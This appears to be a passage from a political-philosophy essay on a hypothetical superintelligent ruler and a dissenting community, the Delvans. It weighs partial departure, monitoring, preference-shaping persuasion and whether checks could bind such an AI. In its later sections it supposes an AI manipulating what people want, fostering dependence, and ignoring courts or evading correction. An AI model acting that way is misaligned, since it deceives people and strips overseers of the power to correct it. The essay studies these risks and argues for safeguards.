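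Free movement helps a Delvan who wants a tutor, but not one who dislikes the tutors, since every other community has them too. It becomes more important if the Delvans gain more power over their own members. It doesn't help young children, who live where their parents do, or people who, like the girl in Okin's objection, have no realistic chance to leave. If the order made life outside the delta attractive enough, free movement could also slowly empty it.

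### Partial departure

The most likely result of negotiations is partial departure. The Delvans would rule themselves in everything except weapons, dangerous AI and the basic rights of their members, with their own courts, schools, taxes and rules of membership. They would keep their votes in the assembly only on those three subjects. This is closer to the Cook Islands' free association with New Zealand than to full independence, because the order could still use force in the delta over those subjects.

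Bostrom and colleagues mention that a dangerous technology could be contained by controlling it centrally or by monitoring for any move to use it destructively. Monitoring would leave the Delvans more freedom, because inspectors could visit their laboratories and data centres and otherwise stay away. Much would depend on who defined "dangerous AI". If the superintelligence could add any computer to the list, it could gain control of the delta's banks and hospitals, so additions should need the judge's approval.

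The dispute about tutors would return as a dispute about basic rights. The assembly wanted tutors partly so that children could report abuse. The order could protect children in other ways, for example by sending a human visitor, acceptable to both sides, to meet each child alone once a year. The visitor would ask about mistreatment and explain that the child is free to leave the delta later. A short list of rights, covering physical safety, freedom to leave and enough knowledge to use that freedom, is compatible with Delvan schooling. If the list also included the best available education, it would require the tutors.

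Partial departure would probably satisfy the Delvans who voted to leave because of the tutors. It would not satisfy anyone who voted to leave because they want no machine to have final authority over them.

### A ruler that shapes what people want

Most of these safeguards depend on somebody complaining, voting or moving. Governments have long used schools and propaganda to discourage opposition, but a superintelligence that taught children, chose the news and kept lonely people company could do this far more effectively. Suppose the tutor law had gone ahead, and a poll twenty years later found that only 12 per cent of Delvans wanted to leave. The result could be the same whether parents had found the tutors good for their children or the tutors had taught a generation not to mind.

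Research on today's chatbots is mixed on how easy this would be. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

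Part of the reason was a lack of opportunity, since 40 per cent of the group with the persuading chatbot never saw it mention a basic income. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study, although they sent about as many messages during the study as other participants. A ruling superintelligence would have far more opportunities to persuade, and its subjects could not switch to a competitor. Velez and colleagues also tested a deliberately restrained instruction on a single issue, with participants who knew they were in a study. Their results are reassuring about today's chatbots, but much less so about a superintelligence that runs the schools.

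Open persuasion works better and can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one conversation remained a month later. Open persuasion can also change what people do, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in two experiments with 14,779 British adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In the second, a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points.

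Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. This suggests that a ruler might prevent a referendum on leaving without changing anyone's mind, by making sympathisers less inclined to sign the petition for one. That is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested encouragement rather than discouragement. They also paid participants and asked for actions that demanded little of them.

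High satisfaction would not be enough either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common kind found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. The study mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some users may simply like to defer. Still, a ruler that aimed for high approval might get it by making people dependent.

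Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's influence to build up across a whole culture. They point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art in some ways flourishes more than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Delvan festivals could likewise flourish long after the Delvans had stopped deciding how to raise their children. Their argument rests on incentives and history rather than measurement. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts depict society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed their course. The Delvans' referendum is an example of such resistance. His objection is strongest for the years before any AI has the final say, while governments and companies still need people's work.

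Forbidding the ruler to influence people would not be enough, because anything that teaches or advises people influences them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should instead ask which influences on people's values are acceptable. Among other conditions, they want the resulting changes to rest on good information, involve no manipulation and be endorsed by people on reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of preference, and concludes that designers need to understand what causes a change. A poll of the Delvans would not show why their preferences had changed.

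Some rules could help uncover it. The order could hold votes on departure every fifteen years, so that nobody could treat the absence of a petition as consent. Auditors could check what tutors told Delvan children about their own people. Velez and colleagues point out that even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, where outsiders can look for it. Some districts could also stay free of tutors. If parents there saw how tutored children turned out and then chose tutors for their own, their change of opinion would look more genuine. A people that had partly departed could offer the same kind of comparison for the rest of humanity. All this requires auditors and records that the ruler does not influence, and a world that it runs may have few of them.

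### Whether a wise ruler needs checks

A benevolent superintelligence might know better than the Delvans what was good for their children, and it might be right about the tutors. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether such an AI could learn people's preferences without asking and anticipate how they will change. If people's interventions only made decisions worse, wanting to take part in politics might come to seem "quaint and perverse". On this view, safeguards would mostly keep the AI from correcting the Delvans' mistakes.

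The usual reply is that even a kind master is a master. *Digital Domination* (2025) sets out the republican idea of freedom behind this reply, which is close to Iris Marion Young's. On this view, an unaccountable power to interfere is domination even if nobody uses it, so the Delvans are dominated however well the superintelligence treats them. But the reply will not persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives go and sees no harm in power that a ruler never misuses.

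A lack of evidence is a more serious problem for the view that no checks are needed. Rost notes that people can trust an expert whose reasoning they cannot follow if they can check the expert's record. To check a superintelligence's record, they would need to know whether test scores, health figures and surveys measured what mattered, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to judge that. It could also influence these results.

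Even a small chance that the superintelligence is badly wrong can justify a check on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-rule lowers the Delvans' wellbeing by 2 per cent if the superintelligence is right about them, and prevents a 50 per cent loss if it is badly wrong. Self-rule is worth having if the chance that the superintelligence is badly wrong is more than about 4 per cent. If the safeguards would work only half the time they are needed, the threshold rises to about 7 per cent. Someone who wants an unchecked ruler would have to show that the risk is lower than this, or that self-rule lowers wellbeing by much more. Their evidence would have to come from sources the ruler does not control, and it would have to cover the ruler's future versions too.

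### Whether any check could bind it

The opposite objection is that a superintelligence could evade any rule its subjects wrote. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and that AI could replace them. A court could then enforce a ruling against a superintelligence only as far as the superintelligence allowed.

Rost considers how such an AI might still accept correction. It might value doing so, or it might be built so that it could not evade correction however capable it was. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either in an AI that powerful. Rost adds that the AI might conclude for itself that it governs better if people trust it. Defenders of safeguards have to show that at least one of these can work, and they have not done so yet.

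A ruler able to break its rules may have no reason to do so. Officials often obey courts that could not physically force them to. A superintelligence that meant well but made mistakes could likewise treat a veto or a judgment as a limit it had good reason to keep. Safeguards are most useful with that kind of ruler, because it would respect them and its mistakes would still need correcting. Those who think all safeguards are useless would also have to show that a ruler able to break its rules would eventually break them, whatever its makers did.

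None of the listed safeguards would stop a hostile superintelligence, but neither would a right to leave. A superintelligence that ignored its judges would also ignore the Delvans' declaration of independence. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to give any AI the final say while people can still refuse, but it does not show that a right to leave is better than the other safeguards.
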